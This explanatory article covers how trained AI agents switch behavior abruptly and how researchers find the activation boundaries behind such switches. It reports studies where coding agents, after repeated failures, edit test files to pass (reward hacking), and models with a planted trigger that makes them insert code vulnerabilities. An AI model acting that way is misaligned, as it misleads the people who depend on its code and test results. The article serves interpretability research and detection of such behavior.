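# Abrupt behavioral switches in trained agents and the activation boundaries behind them

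## Behavioral switches and the activations behind them

A behavioral switch is a change from one recognizable mode of behavior to another, caused by a comparatively small change in input or internal state. Trained AI agents switch in many settings. For example, a game-playing agent stops exploring and heads straight for a reward it has found, a chatbot that was answering questions refuses one, and a coding agent that was working honestly starts to cheat. Researchers can record a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on either side of a switch and compare them. Much of their work is on whether the activations crossed a boundary, and whether that boundary has a simple description.

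In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave language models bug-fixing tasks whose tests contradict each other, so that no honest fix can pass, and told them not to touch the tests. In a typical cheating run, the agent spends many turns submitting honest fixes and reading the rejections, then opens the test file and changes what the test expects. This is reward hacking, or getting the measured reward by exploiting the task's scoring instead of doing what was asked. Nobody retrained the model between the last honest turn and the edit. It had only received one more rejection, much like the earlier ones, so whatever changed inside the agent must lie in the numbers the network computed from the longer transcript.

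Some activations change before an agent's behavior switches. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempting an impossible coding task. An internal pattern associated with desperation grew stronger after each failure, spiked as the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Such a rise before a switch is not by itself an activation boundary.

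### From a transcript to a point in space

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what the agent has perceived to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a numerical reward, the policy might map a picture of a maze to a move. A language model's policy maps the text so far to a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A command to edit a file is a series of tokens generated this way.

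The network computes its policy in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes new numbers on. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes at a given moment. Just as a list of two numbers locates a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 5,000 numbers locates a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, so we can ask how far apart two activations are or which side of a surface an activation lies on.

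Present-day language models are transformers, and the activation researchers most often read in them is the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each token in the text has its own residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, which is how a rejection from ten turns ago can still influence the next command. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything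 by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

Other agents have a recurrent state, a memory vector that the network updates at each time step using the previous state and the latest observation. If that vector is the agent's only memory, it holds everything the agent retains about an episode, so it is the obvious place to look for a boundary.

### Directions and boundaries

An activation with only two numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane. An arrow of length one from the origin to (0.6, 0.8) represents a direction. The projection of an activation on this direction is a weighted sum, 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, so (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4 and (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6. The points whose projection is exactly 2 form a line at right angles to the arrow, with (1, 1) on one side and (3, 1) on the other. Moving a point parallel to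 this line changes both of its numbers but not its projection. For example, (5, −2) is far from (1, 1) but also has a projection of 1.4.

When an activation has three numbers, the points of equal projection form a plane, and when it has more, they form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space it divides. The hyperplane's equation is w · h = b, where h is the activation, w is the direction, b is the threshold, and the dot stands for the weighted sum.

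An activation boundary is a surface in activation space that separates one behavior from another. It can be a hyperplane, a curved surface, or several separate pieces. If the network samples its output at random, the natural boundary is the set of points where the two behaviors are equally likely. A researcher also has to specify the layer and moment at which to read the activation, and how much of the subsequent output counts as the behavior. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of pushing language models along the direction of a single neuron, found that the point where behavior flips depends on how much of the output is scored.

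For some agents, a boundary exists almost by definition. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is constant around any state inside a region and can change only where regions meet. The theorem is about environment states, but similar reasoning applies to an agent that chooses its action from its recurrent state. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) describes such an agent. A small readout network scores every option and the agent picks the one with the highest score, which divides the space of recurrent states into one region per option. When the agent changes rules, its recurrent state has moved from one region into another.

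An abrupt switch in behavior almost has to coincide with the activations crossing a boundary, because the readout maps different regions of activation space to different actions. Evidence is needed to establish the shape of those regions and what moves the activations from one to another. For a language model, even the existence of a boundary needs evidence, because the residual stream at one layer and one token only partly determines the output.

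### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of behavioral switches often conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that the behavior changes abruptly, that a boundary in activation space marks the change, and that the boundary can be described in only a few dimensions.

Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of cheating at every turn, and its activation is always (1, 1). The agent will work honestly for a while and then cheat, which looks to an observer like a sudden change of mode. But the activation is the same before the cheat as before each honest turn, and only the random draw differs, so no surface in activation space can separate the cheating turn from the honest ones.

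Abrupt switches can also correlate with how much a projection has changed rather than with its level. Suppose one run starts with a projection of 1 and switches on reaching 3, while another starts at 4, drifts up to 5 and never switches. The size of the rise distinguishes the two runs, but no threshold on the level does. The cheating coding agents come close to this pattern, since 73% of the runs that never cheat also reach the level at which Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw others cheat. That finding counts against a fixed threshold along the one direction they tested, which they had constructed beforehand from stories about tasks going badly, but it doesn't exclude a boundary that uses more of the activation. If another direction stored the run's starting level, a flat boundary in the two directions together would separate the runs that switch from those that don't.

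A boundary can be perfectly sharp and still need many dimensions. Let an activation have 1,000 numbers, and let the agent refuse a request whenever an even number of them are positive. Every activation is then on a definite side. But someone who knew 999 of the numbers, and not the sign of the last, would have no idea which side it was. A low-dimensional boundary is the opposite case: position along one or a few directions is enough to tell which side an activation is on, and the remaining directions can vary freely. Real behaviors may differ in this respect even when they look alike. One direction suffices to control a model's refusals of harmful requests, while five do not reliably control its refusals of harmless requests under an instruction to refuse everything, according to Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. (They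 counted the directions needed to control the behavior, which need not equal the number needed to read it.)

The dimensionality of a boundary is also easy to confuse with that of the path an agent takes through activation space. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) examined recurrent agents that explore until they first reach a high reward, then follow a shorter, fixed route to it. Agents trained for longer lifetimes behaved more adaptively, and their recurrent states spread over more dimensions. This spread is only weak evidence of how many dimensions separate exploring from exploiting, because a path through fifty dimensions can still cross a flat boundary defined by a single direction.

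A one-dimensional boundary also doesn't imply an abrupt switch. If the probability of refusing rises slowly and evenly along one direction, there is a one-dimensional boundary where it passes one half, but the behavior changes gradually there.

All three hold in an experiment in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. A Llama model was given symbolic sums of the form a+b= while the experimenters pushed its activation toward the direction of one neuron in layer 19. They measured the push by the cosine of the angle between the activation and that direction, which is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they line up. The model added until the cosine reached about 0.3, then switched abruptly to multiplying. From about 0.75, its output began to degrade. The study describes the switch as crossing the boundary of a basin, a region of activation space within which the network's computation pulls nearby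 points toward similar outcomes. Because the experimenters supplied the push, the result establishes that such a boundary exists along that direction, but not whether the model crosses it without intervention.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations and a threshold. Researchers record activations from cases with known labels, such as runs where the agent went on to cheat and runs where it did not, and fit the weights and threshold that best separate them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used probes to measure how well a flat boundary can separate classes at each layer, without changing the network.

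Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models with a planted trigger, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 50%.) However, probing is correlational, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists among its known shortcomings. A probe shows what can be decoded from an activation, but the network may not use that information.

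Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs in order to change its behavior. In the two-number example, adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.8). This raises the projection from 1.4 to 2.4, which crosses the line at 2. A dose-response curve plots the rate of a behavior against the strength of the added vector.

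Ablation removes a component of the activations, such as their projection on one direction, to see what depends on it. Applied to (1, 1), it subtracts 1.4 times the direction and leaves (0.16, −0.12). Every activation then has a projection of zero on that direction, so the network can no longer use it to tell cases apart. For Wang and colleagues, steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to induce a behavior, and ablation gives complementary evidence on whether the behavior needs it.

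### Sudden changes of other kinds

A behavioral switch, as the term is used here, happens while a trained network runs with fixed weights. Networks can also change strategy suddenly during training, as their weights change. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, trained 99 tiny networks to choose between two options using two inputs, the motion of a stimulus and its color. At first only motion predicted the right answer. Later color predicted it too, with no cue to mark the change.

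Each input was multiplied by a weight and a gate, and training penalized large gates but not large weights. A network could therefore learn about color in the weight while a nearly closed gate kept that knowledge from affecting its answers. In 46 of the 99 networks, accuracy then jumped more steeply than in any control network for which color never became useful. The jump came on average about 175 trials after color became informative, and accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 66% to 86% around it. The same stimulus could get a different answer afterwards because the network now computed a different function. The agents in *Learning Not to Learn* also improve with experience, but within an episode their recurrent state is what changes, so their shift from exploring to exploiting does count as a behavioral switch.

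Agents can also fail abruptly as their tasks grow. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had language-model agents move objects between rooms and containers in a simulated puzzle, and varied how many rooms, containers and items the agents had to track. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 of these and never with 20 or more, and its success rate dropped at about 14 in a finer scan. The drop came at about 10 for Llama-3 70B and about 19 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only as an operational term for a steep fall between neighboring settings on their grid.

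The steep curve here compares separate runs on tasks of different sizes. Within a single run, the decline was less sudden. Near the critical size, Claude Haiku 4.5's record of the puzzle matched the true state 84% of the time three steps before its first invalid action, 68% and 51% on the next two steps, and 39% at the invalid action. That record was part of the agent's explicit working memory, which the simulator could check item by item, so the experiment does not show what the activations were doing.

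## How a continuous network produces an abrupt change

Almost every operation inside a neural network is continuous, so a small enough change in an activation causes only a small change in everything the network computes from it. An agent built on such a network can still change its behavior abruptly. Its readout, the step that turns scores into an action, can produce a different action after a tiny change in the scores. Feedback can enlarge a small difference each time the agent's output or memory becomes its next input. The environment can also lead from two nearly identical situations to opposite outcomes, in which case the network may contain no boundary.

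### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an agent scores "answer" at 5.00 and "refuse" at 4.99. It always takes the higher-scoring option, so it answers. If the score for "refuse" rises by 0.02, the agent refuses instead. The activation boundary lies where the margin, the gap between the top two scores, is zero.

An agent that samples its actions hardly changes its behavior at the point where an agent that always takes the top-scoring action switches from answering to refusing. With two options, the sampling agent refuses with probability sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score for refusing minus the score for answering. The difference d is also the log-odds of refusing, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. In the example, d rises from −0.01 to 0.01, so the probability of refusing rises only from 49.75% to 50.25%.

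Over a wider range, probabilities can change steeply too. Suppose the log-odds of refusing rise in a straight line as a prompt becomes more alarming:

| Log-odds of refusing | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Every step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the two steps next to zero add 38 percentage points each to the probability, while the outermost steps add less than 2 points each. The change therefore looks like a switch when plotted as a probability and a straight line when plotted as log-odds. The Bayesian model of prompts and steering in a later section relies on this difference.

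In real language models, rounding errors can change which token the readout picks. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round differently, always taking the top-scoring token. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 math prompts produced different texts. Rounding errors built up in every run, even when the texts agreed, but the diverging runs had a much smaller margin between the top two scores at the point where the texts split. The median margin there was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matching points in runs that agreed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also attributes such splits to near-ties. In its tests of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of outputs diverged in a 16-bit format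 and 2.2% in a 32-bit one.

Crossing a token boundary, however, often changes the text without changing the behavior. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in the two formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result 98% of the time.

Developers can train a model to produce fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, penalized small margins during fine-tuning, which reduced token flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before, so the training made near-ties rarer but no less fragile.

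### Feedback inside the agent

A readout can flip only when the scores are already close. Feedback can start from a slight preference and build it into a firm one. Let q, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent's memory gives to plan A over plan B, and let each value determine the next by the rule

q′ = sigmoid(b(q − 0.5)),

where b, the gain, sets how strongly the new value responds to the old one. With b = 8, a start of 0.49 leads to 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.35, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.04, and then settles near 0.02. A start of 0.51 follows the mirror image of this path and settles near 0.98. With b = 3, both starts return to 0.5.

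The path from 0.49 would look like a sudden change of mind to someone watching. q falls only to 0.42 in the first three steps, then to 0.10 in the next three. The difference grows by a similar factor at each step, so no separate event sets off the faster fall.

The slope of the rule determines the gain at which this begins. A sigmoid's slope is its output times one minus its output, so the slope of the rule is b·q′(1 − q′). At q = 0.5 the output is also 0.5 and the slope is b/4, so each step multiplies a small deviation from 0.5 by about b/4. With b = 8 the deviation doubles at each step, from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04, and with b = 3 it shrinks by a quarter. Values near 0.5 therefore move away from it when b is greater than 4. When b is less than 4, the slope is below 1 everywhere, because q′(1 − q′) never exceeds one quarter. Any two starting values then move closer together at every step, and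 all of them converge to 0.5.

When b is above 4, the growth stops because the sigmoid flattens toward its ends. Near 0.02, the slope with b = 8 is only 0.17, so the rule shrinks small deviations. The agent is then bistable, meaning that it has two stable resting states under identical settings and its history determines which one it occupies.

It leads to a second effect if outside pressure can shift the rule's midpoint. Replace 0.5 with a threshold c, keep b at 8, and let q settle after each change in c:

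| Threshold c | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting value of q as c rises | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.937 | 0.004 |
| Resting value of q as c falls again | 0.996 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

As c rises, q barely changes until c passes 0.633, where the upper resting state disappears and q collapses. Lowering c back to 0.60 does not restore q, which stays low until c falls below 0.367, where the lower resting state disappears. This dependence on the path c has taken is called hysteresis. At c = 0.50, for example, q is 0.979 if c rose from below 0.367 and 0.021 if c fell from above 0.633. An agent with such a loop could stay in a bad mode long after the cause had weakened.

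*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) proves these results for a model of human conversation, in which q is the probability that one partner tries to repair a misunderstanding. At each tipping point, the slope at the resting state is exactly 1, which gives b·q(1 − q) = 1 and c = q − ln(q/(1 − q))/b. For b = 8, the solutions are q = 0.854 with c = 0.633, and q = 0.146 with c = 0.367. As the slope approaches 1, q recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so random fluctuations should grow before the collapse.

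Some reasoning methods create a loop like this in language models by feeding a weighted mixture of tokens back into the model instead of a single token. Backour (2026) studied these methods in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. For two tokens, and a network that carries the mixture faithfully, the readout and feedback follow the same rule in different notation, and the critical coupling of 2 corresponds to b = 4. Backour measured the coupling while Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B generated text. It was mostly above 2, and mixtures that began just above and just below one half moved to opposite ends. Dividing the scores by a large enough temperature brought the coupling below 2, and different starting mixtures then converged. The experiment combined the two tokens' scores linearly by design, so it isolates the readout and feedback from anything else the network does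 to a mixture.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a feedback loop that runs through the whole network. Jones gave released models a fixed prompt followed by one input, then repeatedly replaced that input with the probability-weighted average of the model's own next tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the slope of this loop is the product of a network gain and a readout gain. The readout gain is large when several tokens compete and close to zero when one dominates. At a high enough temperature, the loop provably has a single resting state, but for this model the proof applies only at temperatures in the thousands. At ordinary temperatures, Jones found bistability. With the same model, temperature and steering vector, the loop endlessly repeated "is it" from one starting point and paragraphs beginning "The existence" from another.

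Ordinary text generation differs from both experiments because it samples one token at a time and keeps the earlier text. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 rounds, grouped the endings into clusters, and tested whether an inserted passage could move a run out of its cluster for good. Two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling alone, so different endings by themselves are poor evidence of bistability. Whether a change lasted depended heavily on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved a run out of its original cluster for good in about 36% of cases. When it kept everything, the rate passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

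A hysteresis loop in recorded data doesn't establish two stable states either, because slow memory alone can produce one. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a numerical emotional state that falls and then recovers. The area between the two paths was zero when nothing carried over between steps, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with strong inertia. Holding the input constant and waiting can distinguish the two cases, since the gap will close if it comes from lag but persist if there are two stable states.

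Feedback can also send nearby starting states along different paths to the same result. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly updating an internal state. Two almost identical starting states could both reach the right solution, one directly and the other after a long detour past nearly correct answers. On hard puzzles, the borders between fast and slow starts were fractal, meaning intricate at every magnification. A threshold along one direction, however sharp, could not describe such a border. Transformers also update their residual stream from layer to layer, so some kind of amplification may occur even within a single pass. The basin in which a Llama model kept adding instead of multiplying suggests this.

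### When the environment makes the difference

A small shift in where a ball is released, from one side of a ridge to the other, changes which valley it rolls into. The bottom of each valley is an attractor, a state or pattern toward which a system tends, and the starting positions that lead there form its basin. In this example, the basin is made up of physical states rather than activations.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes how such a border affects an agent's value function, its estimate of future reward. Two states can be arbitrarily close and still go to different attractors, so the true value can jump between them. If one outcome is worth +100 and the other −100, an estimate that averages the two is 0, which is wrong for both outcomes.

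A smooth policy can produce an abrupt change in behavior. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which the state is a number between −1 and 1 and the policy multiplies it by a constant, such as 2. The environment clips the result to that range and uses it as the next state. A start of 0.001 reaches 1 in ten steps, and a start of −0.001 reaches −1. The policy is linear, and its first actions in the two runs differ by only 0.004, but because the environment feeds each action back as the next state, the difference doubles with each step until the states reach the limits. The paper also proves that a state's value can stop being a smooth function of the state once nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks the importance of later rewards.

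The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate. A small gap between them grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt) over t steps. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 92 steps. When λ is positive but the trajectories stay within a bounded region, the system is usually chaotic.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained agents that control simulated bodies. In one test, they changed a walking figure's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged markedly after 50 steps and earned quite different rewards, even though the policy and the simulator were both deterministic. With a controller that took no actions, the exponent was zero in every task. With trained policies, it was positive in the walking and running tasks under all three training algorithms, but in simpler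 tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the three algorithms produced negative exponents. The chaos therefore came from the interaction between the policy and the simulator. These policies set continuous controls instead of choosing from a list of actions, so there was no top-ranked action that could switch.

Once one simulated walker has stumbled and another has not, the two agents receive different observations, so their activations differ too. A linear probe may then separate the runs perfectly, but it could be detecting the consequences of the split rather than its cause. A better test is to give the network nearly identical observations outside the simulator and see whether its action jumps. The same caution applies to coding agents, because one wrong character in a command can replace a result with an error message, and everything the agent does afterward may look like a new mode of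 behavior.

### How training sharpens a switch

Training can make these responses steeper. In one of Backour's experiments, a model had to name the color of an input that was half one word and a quarter each of two others, such as blood, grass and sky. Faithful mixing would give the first word's color a probability of 50%. Across several such blends, the model gave that color an average probability of 99.5%. Backour also scored whole networks on a scale where 1 means faithful mixing and 0 means a hard threshold at one half. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33, while untrained networks of the same design averaged 0.73. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13 with training and 0.61 without, so the larger model ended up closer to a hard threshold after training.

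Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a decision because it rewards good choices rather than well-calibrated probabilities. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a small synthetic world. They trained language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in a templated language of 108 tokens. Their main model had 10.7 million parameters, and the largest had 85 million.

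In a typical puzzle, the agent faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so that only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces the same observation, "nothing". After k failures with the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed as

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

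which is 5% at the start, 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. In log-odds this is another straight line, on which each failure adds ln 5, or about 1.6.

The scripted player behind the training games switched to the hammer with this probability, and the models learned to do nearly the same. They gave the hammer 22% of the probability they assigned to the two tools after one failure and 56% after two, so a single extra failure shifted the probability only gradually.

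If the next attempt is the last, the hammer succeeds with probability p, the probability that the lock has changed, and the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − p). The hammer is the better choice once p exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. After one failure, the key succeeds 63% of the time and the hammer 21%. After two, the hammer succeeds 57% of the time and the key 35%. Choosing the worse tool with any nonzero probability lowers the expected reward, so the best policy is a step function that always picks the key after one failure and the hammer after two.

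Reinforcement learning moved the models toward that step. Training lowered the hammer's share after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised its share after two failures from 56% to 77%. The second failure therefore added 67 percentage points, up from 34 before training. In log-odds, the difference between these averages grew from about 1.5 to 3.4, so the change also became steeper on that scale, which a sigmoid alone would not explain. A sharper activation boundary could plausibly accompany this change, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured action probabilities and did not look inside the models to test for one.

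The sharpening occurs only if the model sometimes switches successfully during training. The algorithm has the model attempt each puzzle several times and reinforces attempts that earn more than the group's average. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group. The researchers made early switching rarer in the original training games. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions that followed two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning cut the hammer's remaining small probability by a quarter to a half.

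Near the limit, the outcome of training was close to all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine tested rules (each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool), 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate before training. With about 35 such groups, a run was as likely to succeed as to fail. That figure is specific to this world and training recipe, but success clearly depended on the amount of experience. At 1 in 232, where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four or eight times as much training.

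The same researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining, on single decisions from the game. Its later training stages made the model switch more readily after one failure. It could not play whole games reliably enough for them to apply reinforcement learning, so they measured the sharpening only in small models in a world built for the purpose.

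## How researchers test whether a boundary causes a switch

An activation boundary causes a switch if pushing the activation across it changes the behavior, and if the activation also crosses it when the network switches on its own. Researchers usually start by labeling episodes by behavior and recording activations from before the behavior appears. They then fit a direction, check it on new cases, steer along it, ablate it, and compare the results with those from random directions of equal size. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied nearly all of these steps to one of the ways Llama 3.3 70B responds to awkward requests.

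### From labels to a direction

The later tests depend on how reliably the responses are labeled. In Jalal-Kamali's study, six language models acted as judges and labeled responses without being told which model had written them. Each response got the label most often chosen by the judges, excluding the model that wrote it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.90 when separating resistance to an instruction from compliance, but only 0.41 when separating three kinds of compliance. A probe trained on the three compliance labels would be learning a distinction that the judges could not make reliably.

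Researchers have to use an activation from before the behavior, but how long before varies. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), probes predicted refusal poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

The simplest way to fit a direction is to take the difference of means:

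w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,

where m₁ is the average activation in episodes that switched, m₀ is the average in those that did not, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The main alternative is a linear probe, which picks the w and b that make sigmoid(w · h + b) match the labels best. The two often perform alike. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, classified answers as correct or incorrect by whichever average activation was nearer, and came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe.

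A good fit to the training episodes is very little evidence of a boundary, because with 5,000 numbers per activation and only 200 episodes, some hyperplane will almost always separate the episodes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The direction must therefore also work on held-out cases that are not near-copies of the training cases. Cho and colleagues put all answers to a given question in either the training set or the held-out set. Even so, probes trained on one set of questions averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 AUROC on three other sets, depending on the model.

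Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted the response mode with 87% accuracy, compared with 72% for a baseline that used only the prompt. If a probe succeeds on held-out cases, the activation carries information about the coming behavior. The margin over such a baseline measures how much the probe improves on predictions from the prompt alone.

### Steering, ablation and random directions

To find out whether the network uses the information that a probe reads, researchers intervene. Steering replaces the activation h with

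h′ = h + αw,

where α is the strength. Jalal-Kamali raised the behavior from 0% to 86% of responses this way. As in the experiment that pushed a Llama model from adding to multiplying, this doesn't show that the network takes the same route when left alone.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between layers because activations differ in length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore also reports ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, the size of the change relative to the original activation. Strong steering can make a model's output incoherent. When Srivastav steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese at its last layer, nearly all the output became Chinese at every strength above zero, but it tended to become repetitive. Wang and colleagues count a steered response as a success only if it shows the target behavior and is coherent.

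Ablation, which tests whether the behavior needs the direction, set every projection to zero in the first section. Srivastav set it to the average instead:

h′ = h − (w · (h − μ))w,

where μ is the mean activation. On Chinese prompts, 89% of the unmodified model's output characters were Chinese. Ablation in early and middle layers left that figure unchanged, while ablation at the last layer cut it to 18%, and the model fell back to English. An ablation moves every activation to the same position along w, and that position may itself lie well to one side of the boundary. The behavior that remains can depend on which position the researcher chose.

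Even if ablating one direction has no effect, the network may still be using the information, because other directions can carry copies of it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes one predictive direction after another until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label, then measures the behavior. But Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that this repeated removal also changes activations at random. Mean projection and LEACE remove the target information with fewer unintended changes.

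Finally, the same interventions are repeated with a random direction r of length one, scaled to match:

h′ = h + ‖αw‖r.

At one layer, pushing the activations along Srivastav's language direction made 99.4% of the output Chinese, while equally large pushes in random directions made only 2.7% of it Chinese. The effect was therefore not due to the size of the push alone.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of a random direction is a lenient test. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly four models' outputs respond to small changes in the activation. In a given context, nearly all the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. A random direction mostly misses these, so almost any direction with some influence on the output will have a larger effect.

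A direction taken from an unrelated decision is a tougher control. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, a true-or-false direction of similar size flipped no tool calls. Another tougher control is a direction fitted to shuffled labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how much a direction for correct answers overlapped with the changes its interventions made. The overlap was 0.018, above the 0.014 expected of a random direction but below the 0.023 average for shuffled labels, so the apparent excess over random was not meaningful.

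The control's success rate can also be high. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested which of two values in a prompt a model would report. Swapping activations along one learned direction changed the choice 88% of the time. Swapping them along a random direction, as a control, changed it 58% of the time, so only the difference of 30 percentage points counts as evidence for the learned direction.

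### Measuring sharpness

A dose-response curve can often be summarized as

P(α) = sigmoid(k(α − α₀)),

where α₀ is the strength at which the behavior reaches 50% and k is the steepness. The rate then climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4/k. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its output in code-block markers. It used them on every query below a strength of 2.5 and on none above 3.5, so k was at least about 4.4. The curve needs enough points for this. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report cheating rates of 97%, 39% and 0% at strengths of 0, −0.25 and −0.5, which establishes a large effect but says little about its shape.

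Averaging over prompts can hide sharp switches. If behavior flips instantly on every prompt, but at thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 3, the overall rate rises in a straight line. Plotting each prompt separately avoids this.

A discrete score can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a behavior counts as present only if ten tokens in a row are correct, and each token has the same independent probability of being correct. Raising that probability from 80% to 99% raises the score from 11% to 90%, mostly because of the scoring rule. Token ranks are also discrete scores because they can change only in whole steps.

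Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *CBMAS*, set ranks beside a continuous measure. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, prompts with a reassuring reply (A) and an unsupportive one (B), ending just before the model names its choice. Their steering vector was the average difference between activations for prompts completed with A and with B. They added it at one layer over a range of strengths, and read the effect at later layers by applying the model's output weights there directly. Besides the ranks, they tracked

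Δ(α) = score of A − score of B,

where the scores are the model's raw token scores, or logits.

With the vector added at layer 3, the ranks at layer 4 suggested a tipping point near α = 0, where supportive tokens overtook the others. Ismail and colleagues consider this a coarse indicator, because ranks depend on near-synonyms and how words split into tokens. At layer 6, Δ rose continuously with α, while random and orthogonal control vectors left it flat. They take this as confirmation of the flip.

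A reversed ranking confirms that the direction shifts the model's preference, but not that there is a sharp boundary. The ranking reverses whenever Δ crosses zero, even if Δ changes gradually. A crossing near α = 0 also means that the model was close to indifferent before steering. Better evidence of a sharp switch would be a curve for Δ that stays nearly flat, rises steeply and flattens again.

The steepness of Δ also depended on the layer where they measured it. When they added the vector at the first layer, Δ was steep one layer later but shallow by the last layer. CBMAS covers only the next token, so it doesn't test whether a flip persists through a longer response.

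### Counting dimensions

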